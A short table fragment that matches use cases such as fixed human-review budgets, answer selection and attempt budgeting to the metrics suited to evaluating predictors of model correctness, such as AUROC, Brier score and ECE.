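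| Fixed number of human reviews | Successes among the inputs that skip review | Severity of the accepted failures | ECE, Brier score |
| Choosing among answers to one question | Share of questions on which the chosen answer is right | AUROC within questions | Pooled AUROC |
| Dividing a budget of attempts | Problems solved within the budget | Squared error against expected accuracy | Predictions based on one past outcome |
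| Comparing predictors with no particular user in mind | Brier score compared with a constant prediction | AUROC within tasks, calibration per task, best achievable score | ECE alone, raw Brier scores across systems |
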